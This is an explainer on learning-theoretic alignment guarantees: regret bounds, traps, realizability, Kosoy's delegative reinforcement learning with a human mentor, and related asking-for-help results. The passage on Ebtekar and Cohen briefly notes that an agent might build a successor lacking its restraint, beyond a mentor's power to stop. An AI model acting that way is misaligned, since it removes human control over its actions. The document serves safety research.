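# Learning-Theoretic Alignment Guarantees That Do Not Depend on a Model's Internal Hypotheses

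## What a guarantee from the learning setup says

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build or use it want. Much of the research starts with a finished system. Interpretability researchers examine a trained neural network to find out what it represents about the world, and evaluators test it and record what it does. Another approach uses learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well an algorithm can perform in an environment it does not know at the start. A theorist specifies what the system observes, which actions it can take, whether it can ask anyone for help, and how it uses its data to choose the next action, then proves a limit on how badly the system can do. The proof does not depend on which beliefs the system has formed at any given moment, so nobody has to find out what they are.

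Such a limit still rests on assumptions. It holds for every environment in a class that the theorist specified beforehand, but it guarantees nothing outside that class. The theorist therefore has to answer whether the class contains the environment where the system will run, instead of a question about the inside of the system. This helps only if the question about the environment is easier to answer.

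### Regret on two slot machines

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which here is a number between 0 and 1. A *policy* assigns probabilities to the agent's next action, given the history of everything that has happened so far. An *environment* assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the action. The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments that the learner considers (or the set of human policies, for systems that imitate people). The *prior* is the weights the learner gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. A Bayesian learner then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and rescales the weights so they sum to 1.

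Regret measures the cost of not having known the environment from the start. Write μ for the environment, π for the learner's policy, π* for a reference policy and r_t for the reward at step t. Over a horizon of T steps,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The reference is usually the best policy for μ, in which case regret cannot be negative. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares its agent with a *mentor*, a human whom the agent can ask what to do and who need not be optimal.

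The standard toy case is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with fixed odds. Suppose one machine pays one unit on half of all pulls and the other pays one unit on 60% of them. Over 1,000 pulls, a player who knew the odds would expect 600 units. A player who sticks to the worse machine expects 500, a regret of 100. A player who picks a machine at random each time expects 550, a regret of 50. Both regrets are *linear*, meaning that they double when the number of pulls doubles, because neither player improves.

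A third player pulls each machine 100 times and then commits to whichever paid more. The 100 trial pulls on the worse machine add 10 units of regret. In about 8% of runs, the worse machine happens to pay more during the trial, and the player then loses 0.1 units on each of the remaining 800 pulls, or 80 in all. That adds about 6 to the average, for a total regret of roughly 16. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives T^(2/3) trial pulls per machine, where T is the total number of pulls, as a choice that keeps regret sublinear however close the two machines are. For 1,000 pulls, that is 100 per machine.

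| Player's rule | Regret after 1,000 pulls | Regret after 1,000,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worse machine | 100 | 100,000 |
| A random machine each time | 50 | 50,000 |
| T^(2/3) trial pulls of each, then commit | about 16 | about 1,000 |

*Sublinear* regret grows more slowly than the horizon, so the average per step goes to zero. In the last row that average falls from 0.016 to 0.001. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) treats anything worse than sublinear regret as a failure to learn, and says the regret of good algorithms grows in proportion to the square root of T or even to its logarithm. The calculation leaves out the player's beliefs about which machine is better. Those beliefs may be completely wrong at pull 150, and in 8% of runs they are still wrong when the player commits. The figure of 16 already includes those runs.

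Whether sublinear regret is good enough depends on what a unit of regret represents. If the two machines differed by 0.001, always playing the worse one would add only one unit of regret over 1,000 pulls, so linear regret would hardly matter. But if each unit were a fatal crash, a regret of √1,000 would mean about 32 crashes, which would be unacceptable even though the crash rate was falling. For such harms, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs together. The goal is *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the horizon grows.

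Some theorems have no fixed horizon. They multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. A γ of 0.999, for example, makes the agent look roughly 1,000 steps ahead. Letting γ approach 1 replaces letting T grow. Learning theorists call a hypothesis class *learnable* if one family of policies, with a policy for each γ, brings average regret to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

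### The worst case and the average

A policy has a separate regret in each environment, and there are two common ways to summarise these as one number. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret across the environments in the class. *Bayesian regret* is the average over the class, weighted by the prior.

Worst-case regret and Bayesian regret can differ greatly. Suppose the player knows the odds of the two machines but not which machine has which, so that the class has two members. Over 1,000 pulls, "always play left" has a regret of 0 if the left machine is better and 100 if the right one is, so its worst-case regret is 100. A player whose prior puts 99% on the left machine being better computes a Bayesian regret of 1 for the same policy.

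Because regret against the best policy is never negative, the average is at least as large as any one environment's share of it. Dividing by the prior weight gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(\pi,\mu)\;\le\;\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{\text{prior weight of }\mu}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, which is exactly what the player loses when the unlikely environment is the true one. So a Bayesian guarantee does protect the learner in each environment, but the protection weakens as that environment's prior weight shrinks. The difference can vanish in the long run. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states the theorem for a countable class (one whose members fit on a numbered list) and a prior that gives every member some weight. Under these conditions, average Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when average regret goes to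 zero in every environment.

That theorem does not help with classes that are too rich to learn. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents a result by Laurent Orseau for any class that contains all computable environments. Every policy that is optimal on average over such a class will, in some environment, permanently fall short of the best achievable value by half the maximum. This happens because the agent stops exploring once it expects to gain less from exploring further than it would lose. In the environment where the policy fails, an option the agent has stopped checking later becomes valuable.

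Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whose programme underlies much of this field, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) for guarantees that hold in individual environments and not only on average. We observe only one universe, Kosoy writes, and without such guarantees it is unclear why a policy that does well across an imagined ensemble of environments should do well in ours.

### When the true environment is not in the class

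All the bounds so far assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. This assumption is harmless for slot machines but almost certainly fails for a system operating in the world at large.

A learner's hypotheses cannot include an exact model of the world. The learner has to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so each must take less computation to run than the learner itself, and the world contains the learner's own hardware along with everything else. An exact model of the learner would also lead to a contradiction, because the learner could look up its own predicted action and do the opposite. Other agents cause the same trouble. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating Bob, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes.

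An approximate model is sometimes good enough, but not always. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. If the flips strictly alternate, the learner settles on a probability of one half, which misses the pattern but does little damage. If the flips come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), then at the end of each long run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and more data never reduces this error.

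Low regret inside the hypothesis class does not protect against high regret outside it. *Performance guarantees* gives an example in which one action always loses one unit and the other loses nothing, whatever the agent observes. The class contains only bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the current action. The policy takes the losing action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the other action when the pattern first breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the policy takes the losing action fewer than three times on average and has an excellent regret guarantee. In an environment where the observations always alternate, it takes the losing action forever.

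The essay acknowledges that the example feels contrived, and it is fair to ask why training would ever produce such a policy. But the policy meets the theorem's condition, and a guarantee is supposed to exclude contrived policies too. Enlarging the class only changes which sequences it misses. The class of all environments with finitely many states and no irreversible moves contains the alternating sequence, but it gives vanishing probability to the perfectly regular sequence that marks which whole numbers are square-free (divisible by no perfect square above 1).

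Requiring the policy that does best on average, rather than any policy with low regret, does not fix the problem either. In another of the essay's examples, the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of rewards if the agent keeps taking, until some later turn, an action that reduces its reward. The promise is false, and when that turn comes, a new message makes another false promise. Under some priors, the only hypotheses that predicted any message are those in which the message is true, so each message raises their weight and the agent keeps taking the action for a sizeable share of its life. Every hypothesis in the class is harmless on its own and the class is learnable, but it does not include the environment that sends false messages.

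One response is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, which can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

### Traps

Realizability is one gap. The other would remain even if the learner's hypothesis class contained the truth.

A *trap* is a state that an agent cannot leave and that lowers the reward it can obtain. For example, an agent might have to press one of two buttons at its first step. One button leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to a trap that gives 0 forever. Button A is the safe one in one possible environment, and button B is the safe one in another. Nothing the agent can observe before it presses a button distinguishes the two environments.

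Let p be the probability that the agent presses A. In the first environment it ends up in the bad state with probability 1 − p, so its regret is (1 − p)T. In the second its regret is pT. The two regrets always add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, which grows linearly with T. For T = 1,000, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 500 in both environments, and tossing a coin achieves 500. More computing power or a better learning method would not help, because the agent gets no data before the choice that matters. Leike's thesis takes the example from Marcus Hutter's 2005 work, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

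A prior makes it easy to choose a policy but doesn't ensure that the policy is safe. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* assigns 40% probability to one environment and 60% to the other. The policy that is optimal on average presses the button that is safe in the likelier environment, but its Bayesian regret is still 0.4T.

Kosoy notes that regret includes losses from uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, but not losses from chance within a hypothesis. If we merge the two environments into one in which a fair coin, tossed at the start, decides which button is safe, the reference policy has to press without knowing how the coin fell, so it too earns T/2 on average. An agent that presses either button then has zero regret, even though it still has an even chance of disaster.

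### Why the usual remedies do not suit irreversible harm

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the two-button problem away. Suppose something outside the agent resets it to the start every ten steps, so that 1,000 steps contain 100 episodes. The agent presses A in the first episode, learns from the result, and presses the right button in the other 99. Its regret is at most 10, whether it runs for 1,000 steps or a million.

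The other common assumption applies to Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Theorists assume that the process is *communicating*, meaning that for any two states, some policy eventually takes the agent from the first to the second. The agent can therefore leave the bad state. If leaving takes 50 steps, a wrong press loses about 50 steps' worth of reward once, a loss that becomes a negligible share of the total over a long lifetime. The regret bounds in this literature typically grow with the diameter, the number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are farthest apart.

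Both remedies let the agent find out which button is fatal by pressing it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying every behaviour. This is fine in a game, but they point out that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Similarly, a surgical robot should not learn by trying every possible incision. Training in a simulator, where the agent can be reset, helps only until the agent meets a situation in deployment that the simulator did not contain.

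Plaut and colleagues also identify a subtler version of the assumption. Some theorists compare the agent with the reference policy only on the states that the agent visits. Once the agent is in the bad state, every action is equally good, so by this measure it performs perfectly from then on. The theorem is correct, but its measure doesn't reward the agent for avoiding the bad state.

Dropping these assumptions also makes the computation harder. Kosoy points out that once traps are possible, approximating the policy that is best on average is NP-hard, even for a handful of deterministic hypotheses with few states. Computer scientists expect no efficient general method for NP-hard problems.

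Even when traps are ruled out, a guarantee may not be useful. In Kosoy's example, a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types the right n-bit password, and a wrong password sends the agent back to the beginning. Nothing is irreversible and the environment has a short description, but the agent can only guess. With 30 bits, it needs over 500 million attempts on average. Its regret is eventually sublinear, but the bound is vacuous over any horizon a user would care about.

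The remaining option is to give the agent information that it would otherwise have to learn from its own mistakes. It may start out knowing which actions are safe, or it may be able to ask someone who knows.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy set out such a research programme in 2018 and revised it in 2023. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough to prove that a given AI design is aligned within a stated model. It starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which gives every computable environment some prior weight, with more for simpler ones, and maximizes expected reward. Much of the revised agenda lists problems with AIXI. No computer can run it. It satisfies no regret bound, because the class of environments it considers is full of traps, and that class excludes any world containing another AIXI. Its goals also concern only its own observations,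 whereas people care about things they will never see.

Kosoy claims that a proof lets researchers "reduce the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions of the model", not that it gives certainty. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is their birthday, and accepts that people will have to check the assumptions painstakingly in the actual implementation, perhaps with help from physics or cognitive science. On this view, the alternative is a series of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. Experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether a result applies to a new domain, a larger scale or a different architecture.

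The comparison with cryptography is apt, but it makes alignment proofs look somewhat better supported than they are. Cryptographers rest their proofs on a few mathematical conjectures that many capable people have spent decades trying to break. An alignment proof may rest on a claim about a person, such as that a mentor never takes a disastrous action, and no one has tested claims of that kind nearly as persistently. It is also unclear how such proofs would apply to neural networks. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that researchers still lacked a mathematical description of the hypothesis class that these networks learn.

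Kosoy's research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, had only two people when it sought money for a third, and had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. In that funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes the goal as proving that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions", and lists how agents navigate traps among the things still to be explained. In the 2023 agenda, Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the approach leads to a solution but much less sure that it will arrive in time. By then Kosoy had already proved one result about traps, for an agent that can hand a risky choice to a human adviser.

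## An agent that hands risky choices to a human adviser

In the two-button problem, an adviser who knows which button is safe could choose for the agent, as long as the agent can tell when to ask. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate choices this way. The agent is never reset, and its environment may contain traps, but it still gets close to the best obtainable reward while leaving only a tiny share of its choices to the adviser.

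### The setting

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the reward depends only on the current state. At each step the agent either acts or makes a query, which hands that one step to the mentor. (Kosoy's terms are *advisor* for the mentor and *delegation* for the query.) The mentor's action changes the environment just as the agent's own action would, and the agent sees both the action and the new state. Querying carries no separate penalty, so it reduces reward only if the mentor then does something slow or wasteful.

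The agent starts with N hypotheses and gives them equal weight. Each hypothesis combines a guess about how the environment responds to actions with a guess about what the mentor does in each state. The agent knows the reward function from the start, so it is the same in every hypothesis.

Kosoy multiplies the total discounted reward by 1 − γ, so values and regrets lie between 0 and 1. A normalized regret of 0.1 means the agent loses a tenth of the maximum possible reward. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps.

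To define an acceptable mentor, write Q(s, a, γ) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. As γ approaches 1, Q approaches a limit, Q⁰(s, a). A temporary setback makes no difference to this limit, but a permanent loss lowers it. An action is *safe* in a state if no other action there has a higher Q⁰. It is *long-run optimal* if it is exactly optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so that it wastes no time either. A mentor is *ε-sane* if, in every state, the mentor

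- never takes an unsafe action, and
- takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The second condition is weak. In an environment without traps every action is safe, so an adviser who picks among four actions at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.25. An agent that queried this adviser at every step would act at random forever. The theorem therefore has to show that the agent learns to do better than its adviser.

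The first condition is much harder to meet because it allows no exceptions and covers every state, including states the mentor would never have reached alone. If a surgeon makes a fatal slip once in a million operations, and another technique would have avoided it, that surgeon is not ε-sane for any ε.

### How the agent decides

Kosoy's algorithm adapts posterior sampling, a standard method in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent repeats this cycle:

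1. Every m steps, it draws a hypothesis and adopts a policy that is long-run optimal under that hypothesis. The policy uses only actions that the mentor in the same hypothesis takes with probability above ε.
2. Before each action, it goes through every hypothesis that still has weight. If all of them give the mentor a positive probability of taking this action in this state, the agent takes it. If even one gives a probability of zero, the agent queries.
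3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's choice.
4. It removes any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the rest. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it spends the remainder of the m steps on actions that all the survivors allow, and queries when there are none.

For the check at step 2, the agent uses its own models of the mentor and does not contact the mentor. It can therefore approve an action in a state where it has never seen the mentor act.

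In the two-button problem, the agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, button A is safe and the mentor presses A. Under the second, button B is safe and the mentor presses B. Suppose the agent draws the first hypothesis, so its policy is to press A. The mentor would never press A under the second hypothesis, so the agent queries the mentor. The mentor presses A, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero, and the agent need not ask again. This one query removes regret that no algorithm could avoid without help.

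The same reasoning works whenever the true pair of environment and mentor is still on the list. Any action the agent takes has passed the check against every surviving pair, including the true one, so the real mentor takes that action with positive probability. A sane mentor takes only safe actions, so the action is safe. This holds no matter how wrong the agent's current hypothesis is, so nobody has to inspect it.

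The protection lasts only while the true pair stays on the list, and the threshold can remove it. Kosoy needs the threshold because a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could otherwise keep forcing queries, even though the mentor's answers would barely change the agent's beliefs. With the threshold, every surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least η. When a proposed action triggers a query, one surviving hypothesis assigns a probability above ε to the mentor taking that action and another assigns zero, so the mentor's choice is informative. Kosoy proves that each query yields, on average, at least η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)) units of information, which is roughly proportional to ηε. An agent that starts with N equally likely hypotheses has only ln N units to learn, so it must eventually stop querying.

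The drawback of removing hypotheses is a small chance of discarding the true one. Each time the agent removes hypotheses, the probability that the true one is among them is at most η, and the agent can remove hypotheses at most N − 1 times. Averaged over the prior, the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is therefore at most η(N − 1).

### The bound

Kosoy's main theorem bounds the regret averaged over the N hypotheses. For some constant C, that average is at most

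$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\tau}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta^{2}}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The ηN term covers the runs in which the agent throws away the truth. The next term, τ/m, is the cost of changing plans every m steps. Here τ measures how steeply the value of a state can change with γ, averaged over the hypotheses. In practical terms, it is roughly the number of steps' worth of reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. The square root covers reward lost while following wrong hypotheses, and the last term covers reward lost around queries.

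A lower η reduces the risk of discarding the true hypothesis but leads to more queries to the adviser. A longer interval m means fewer changes of plan but more time spent on each wrong hypothesis. Kosoy balances these by letting η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) while m grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The agent therefore becomes more cautious the further ahead it plans. Because η and m both depend on γ, the designer has to fix the horizon in advance.

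Corollary 1 turns the average into a guarantee for each hypothesis separately. Whichever pair on the list is the true one, for γ close enough to 1,

$$\text{regret}<C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},\qquad \Xi=\Big(N^{6}\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\tau+1)\Big)^{1/4}.$$

The probability that the agent makes more than K queries, over its whole infinite run, is at most

$$C\left(\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}+\frac1K\Big(\frac{N^{6}(\ln N)^{3}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\Big)^{3}\Big)^{1/4}\right).$$

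Regret here is relative to the best possible policy, so a mediocre mentor doesn't limit what the agent can achieve. Without the normalization, regret grows sublinearly, as the three-quarter power of the horizon, and the bound on queries grows as the fourth root of the horizon.

### A worked example

With 10 hypotheses, an ε of 0.1, 4 actions, a τ of 10 and the unspecified constant C set to 1, the four factors in Ξ are 1,000,000, 2.303, 14 and 11. Their product is about 355 million, which has a fourth root of about 137. A normalized regret of 0.1 requires 137 × (1 − γ)^(1/4) to equal 0.1, so 1 − γ is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. The horizon is the reciprocal of 1 − γ, roughly 3.5 trillion steps, or about 112,000 years at one decision per second.

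For this γ, the second term in the query bound is about 587,000 divided by K, which is 0.1 when K is 5.9 million. With the other 0.1 added, the probability that the agent makes more than 5.9 million queries is at most 0.2. That many queries is only about one per 600,000 steps, but a mentor answering one a minute around the clock would need 11 years to answer them all.

The table shows what happens when one input changes.

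| Change to the example | Horizon needed | Queries exceeded with probability at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 trillion | 5.9 million |
| 2 hypotheses instead of 10 | 68 million | 14,000 |
| 20 hypotheses instead of 10 | 295 trillion | 61 million |
| ε of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 6.1 trillion | 10 million |
| τ of 20 instead of 10 | 6.8 trillion | 6.9 million |
| Regret of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 57 trillion | 12 million |

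A worse mentor or a slower recovery from mistakes roughly doubles the horizon, whereas doubling the number of hypotheses, N, multiplies it by 83. The formula has the sixth power of N under a fourth root, but solving for the horizon raises everything to the fourth power, which removes the root. Four of the six powers come from dividing the average regret by each hypothesis's prior weight, 1/N, to get a guarantee for each one. The other two come from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. If an average regret of 0.1 were enough, the same formula would give a horizon of only 355 million steps.

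These figures are what the proof guarantees, and the agent may learn much faster. Kosoy converts queries into lost reward by counting all the reward in the interval around each query, about 1,100 steps here, as lost. The proof then multiplies by 1/η, or 1,000, to cover the case where the true hypothesis has the smallest weight allowed. An agent that had nearly identified the true hypothesis would lose far less. The query figure is also conservative. In an idealized version of the process, where the agent never discards the true hypothesis, the expected number of queries averaged over the hypotheses is at most about 61,000. Covering each of the ten hypotheses separately multiplies that by ten, and limiting the chance of exceeding the bound to a tenth multiplies it by ten again.

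The constant C in Corollary 1 could instead make the horizon longer. With these settings, the four terms of the main theorem add up to about 0.03, which becomes 0.3 for a single hypothesis. If the theorem's own constant is 1, C therefore has to include a factor of three. The horizon is proportional to the fourth power of C, so that factor would make it about 80 times longer.

In the example η is 0.001, so the agent's chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most 0.9% on average, but it could reach 9% for a particular hypothesis. An agent that has discarded it may enter a trap. A regret bound of 0.1 therefore allows an agent to do almost perfectly in nine runs out of ten and fail completely in the tenth. That would be a poor guarantee for surgery or spaceflight, which Kosoy gives as motivating cases, and reducing the risk tenfold makes the horizon 10,000 times longer.

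### What the agent has to start with

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which funded the work, acknowledged "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" when it announced the result in *New paper* (2019). The most serious is that the true pair must be on the list. The agent queries the mentor when its hypotheses disagree, which does not help when they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose that in all ten hypotheses the mentor sometimes opens a certain valve, while the real mentor never does because doing so would flood the plant. The agent can then open the valve without asking. If something happens that every hypothesis ruled out, Bayes' rule requires a division by zero, and Kosoy leaves the agent's behaviour in that case arbitrary.

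A longer list makes this failure less likely, but the horizon grows with the sixth power of the list's length. Ten independent yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 hypotheses, which raises the horizon to about 10²⁵ steps if the other inputs stay the same.

The models of the mentor are at least as hard to get right as the models of the environment. Common mathematical models of human choice give every action some small probability, to allow for mistakes. Such a hypothesis would allow every action at step 2, and the definition of ε-sanity excludes it wherever there are traps. So the designer needs hypotheses that correctly rule out every permanently harmful action in each state.

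Real people also remember what they were doing, while Kosoy's mentor responds only to the current state. A surgeon who is reliable when operating from the first incision may not be reliable when a machine hands over an unfamiliar procedure halfway through. The theorem assumes that the mentor is sane in that situation too.

Plaut and colleagues object that the method needs a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. The update is trivial for ten hypotheses, though someone must also have solved ten Markov decision processes beforehand, but it becomes difficult when the list is long enough to include the true hypothesis. They also object to the finite state space, because a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice. They say Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but that number doesn't appear in Corollary 1. They credit Kosoy's agent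 with reaching optimal reward under a suboptimal mentor, whereas their own guarantee is relative to the mentor.

The reward function also has to be right, because it determines which actions count as safe or optimal. If a designer leaves something important out of it, the highest-scoring action may be one that a decent mentor would never take. The mentor then fails the second condition, and the theorem no longer applies. Some protection remains, because the agent still takes no action that the mentor would never take in that state, as long as the true pair is on the list. But it could still combine acceptable actions into a plan with a bad result. Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that only the mentor knows the reward, but it then requires the optimal action to be the mentor's most likely choice.

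### Corrupted channels and imperfect mentors

Some of the framework's results did not fit into the 2019 paper. One concerns corrupt states, in which the mentor's advice or the reward signal is no longer reliable. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, obtained the same (1 − γ)^(1/4) rate when such states exist, provided that the mentor never enters one from an uncorrupted state and that a good enough action that avoids them is always available. The agent then inherits the mentor's avoidance of tampering as well as of traps. The 2017 post also covers countably infinite lists of hypotheses. Regret still goes to zero for each hypothesis, but without a common rate.

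The proof assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state. One commenter on the post suspected a stronger assumption, that every state can be reached from every other, which would exclude traps. The two-button problem meets the proof's assumption because both outcomes can be reached from the start, even though neither leads back to it.

Kosoy conceded that the demand on the mentor is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", since it assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. If a disaster has a small chance of striking at every step until someone prevents it, any delay loses long-term value. Only the best possible response then counts as safe, and a mentor who could manage that would have little need for the agent.

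*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes the condition. It divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where the disaster is still possible, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In dangerous states, the mentor may lose long-term value at a small rate. In one example, someone has to enter an n-bit code to avert a disaster that strikes with a probability of about n⁻⁵ at each step. The mentor types and deletes at random and takes around 2ⁿ steps to find the code, so the disaster almost certainly comes first. But the mentor recognizes the right code when they see it in full. The agent can therefore type out a candidate and leave the final keypress to the mentor, and its probability of disaster falls towards zero as n grows.

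The bound falls slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4), so a code has to be 16 times longer to halve it. The agent's advantage also comes from its list, which holds a fixed number of candidate codes regardless of their length. The result applies when people can recognize a solution they could not find and the agent already has a short list that contains it.

### A mentor without a model of the mentor

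A later design removes both the short list and the models of the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give their agent a prior over all computable environments, with no limit on the number of states. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar situations to stay good but believes anything new might bring −L. When the best value it can predict falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, less and less often, to learn from what its mentors do.

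The expected number of handovers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With an L of 1,000, a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 100 steps and a w of 0.1, the bound is about 230,000. Lowering w to 0.001 only triples it. By contrast, going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 at the same target regret multiplies Kosoy's bound on queries by three million.

Ebtekar and Cohen accept other limitations in return. They measure regret relative to the best mentor and from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap incurs no further regret. A separate theorem covers disasters, guaranteeing that the agent will not be the first to cause an event that a program of k bits can detect, provided that L is at least 2^(k + c) for some constant c. Each extra bit in the disaster's description therefore doubles the required L, and with it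 the bound on handovers. The rule blocks beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

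## Asking for help in situations never seen before

Kosoy's agent asks for help when the hypotheses on its list disagree about what the mentor would do, so the list has to include the true one. But a doctor who sees an unfamiliar rash can call a colleague without first listing every disease it might be. Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley describe an agent that similarly asks for help when its situation is too far from those in which it has seen the mentor act. This agent has no prior over environments and no model of how its environment works.

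*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning* deals only with survival. At each step the agent observes an input x_t and either takes one of finitely many actions or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. As before, the payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes a payoff, because in real life we see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so the agent learns only from the mentor.

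### Why total regret has to vanish

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs some risk at every step. The table shows how the agent's chance of surviving all T steps depends on how fast the risk per step shrinks as T grows.

| Risk at each step | Survival over 10,000 steps | Survival over 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | effectively zero |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
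| 1/T^(5/4) | 90% | 99% |

In the first row, the average regret per step goes to zero, so the agent would be successful by the standard of an ordinary regret bound. In the second row, the total regret stays constant, and so does the chance of disaster. Survival becomes nearly certain only when the total regret goes to zero, which is called subconstant regret.

The sum of risks can be smaller for a longer run because the designer fixes the run's length, T, in advance and sets the agent's caution accordingly. An agent built for 100 million steps is more careful from its first step than one built for 10,000. Within a single run, the sum can't shrink over time, at least when the mentor is perfect.

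In their slides for a 2025 conference, Plaut and colleagues write the regret with logarithms, where π^m is the mentor's policy:

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

A regret of 0.1 then means, roughly, that the agent's chance of survival is 90% of the mentor's.

### Local generalization

The agent needs some way to use what the mentor did in one situation when it faces another. *Local generalization* is the assumption that for some constant L, and for all inputs x and x′,

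$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Both payoffs on the left are for situation x. One is the payoff of doing what the mentor does in x, and the other is the payoff of doing what the mentor would do in x′. The inequality limits how much the agent can lose by following the mentor's advice for x′ when it is in x, and this limit is proportional to the distance between the two situations.

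Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If L is 0.5 per millimetre, an agent that treats the larger spot as the mentor treated the smaller one lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.05. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, they argue, the two spots are not similar, and a better encoding of the X-ray would place them far apart.

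This answer is correct, but it builds the medical knowledge into the measure of distance. The agent only has to find out how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its memory, without knowing L or writing down the encoding. Whoever supplies those distances must therefore already have made sure they reflect danger.

### Rare queries are fatal in general

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further conditions, an agent whose query rate falls to zero as the horizon grows will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even when the mentor is perfectly safe, and even when the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs beforehand.

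The construction uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with two possible actions. It divides this range into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The wrong action loses no payoff at the edges of a section and the most in the middle, where the loss is L divided by twice the number of sections. Local generalization holds because the loss returns to zero at every edge, yet a query in one section gives no information about the right action in the next.

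With L = 1, a million steps, 1,000 queries and a line cut into about 32,000 sections, the agent can ask for help in at most 3% of the sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and each wrong action carries an average risk of about 1 in 126,000. These risks add up to about 3.8, which leaves a 2% chance of survival. With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections, the chance of survival falls to about four in a million.

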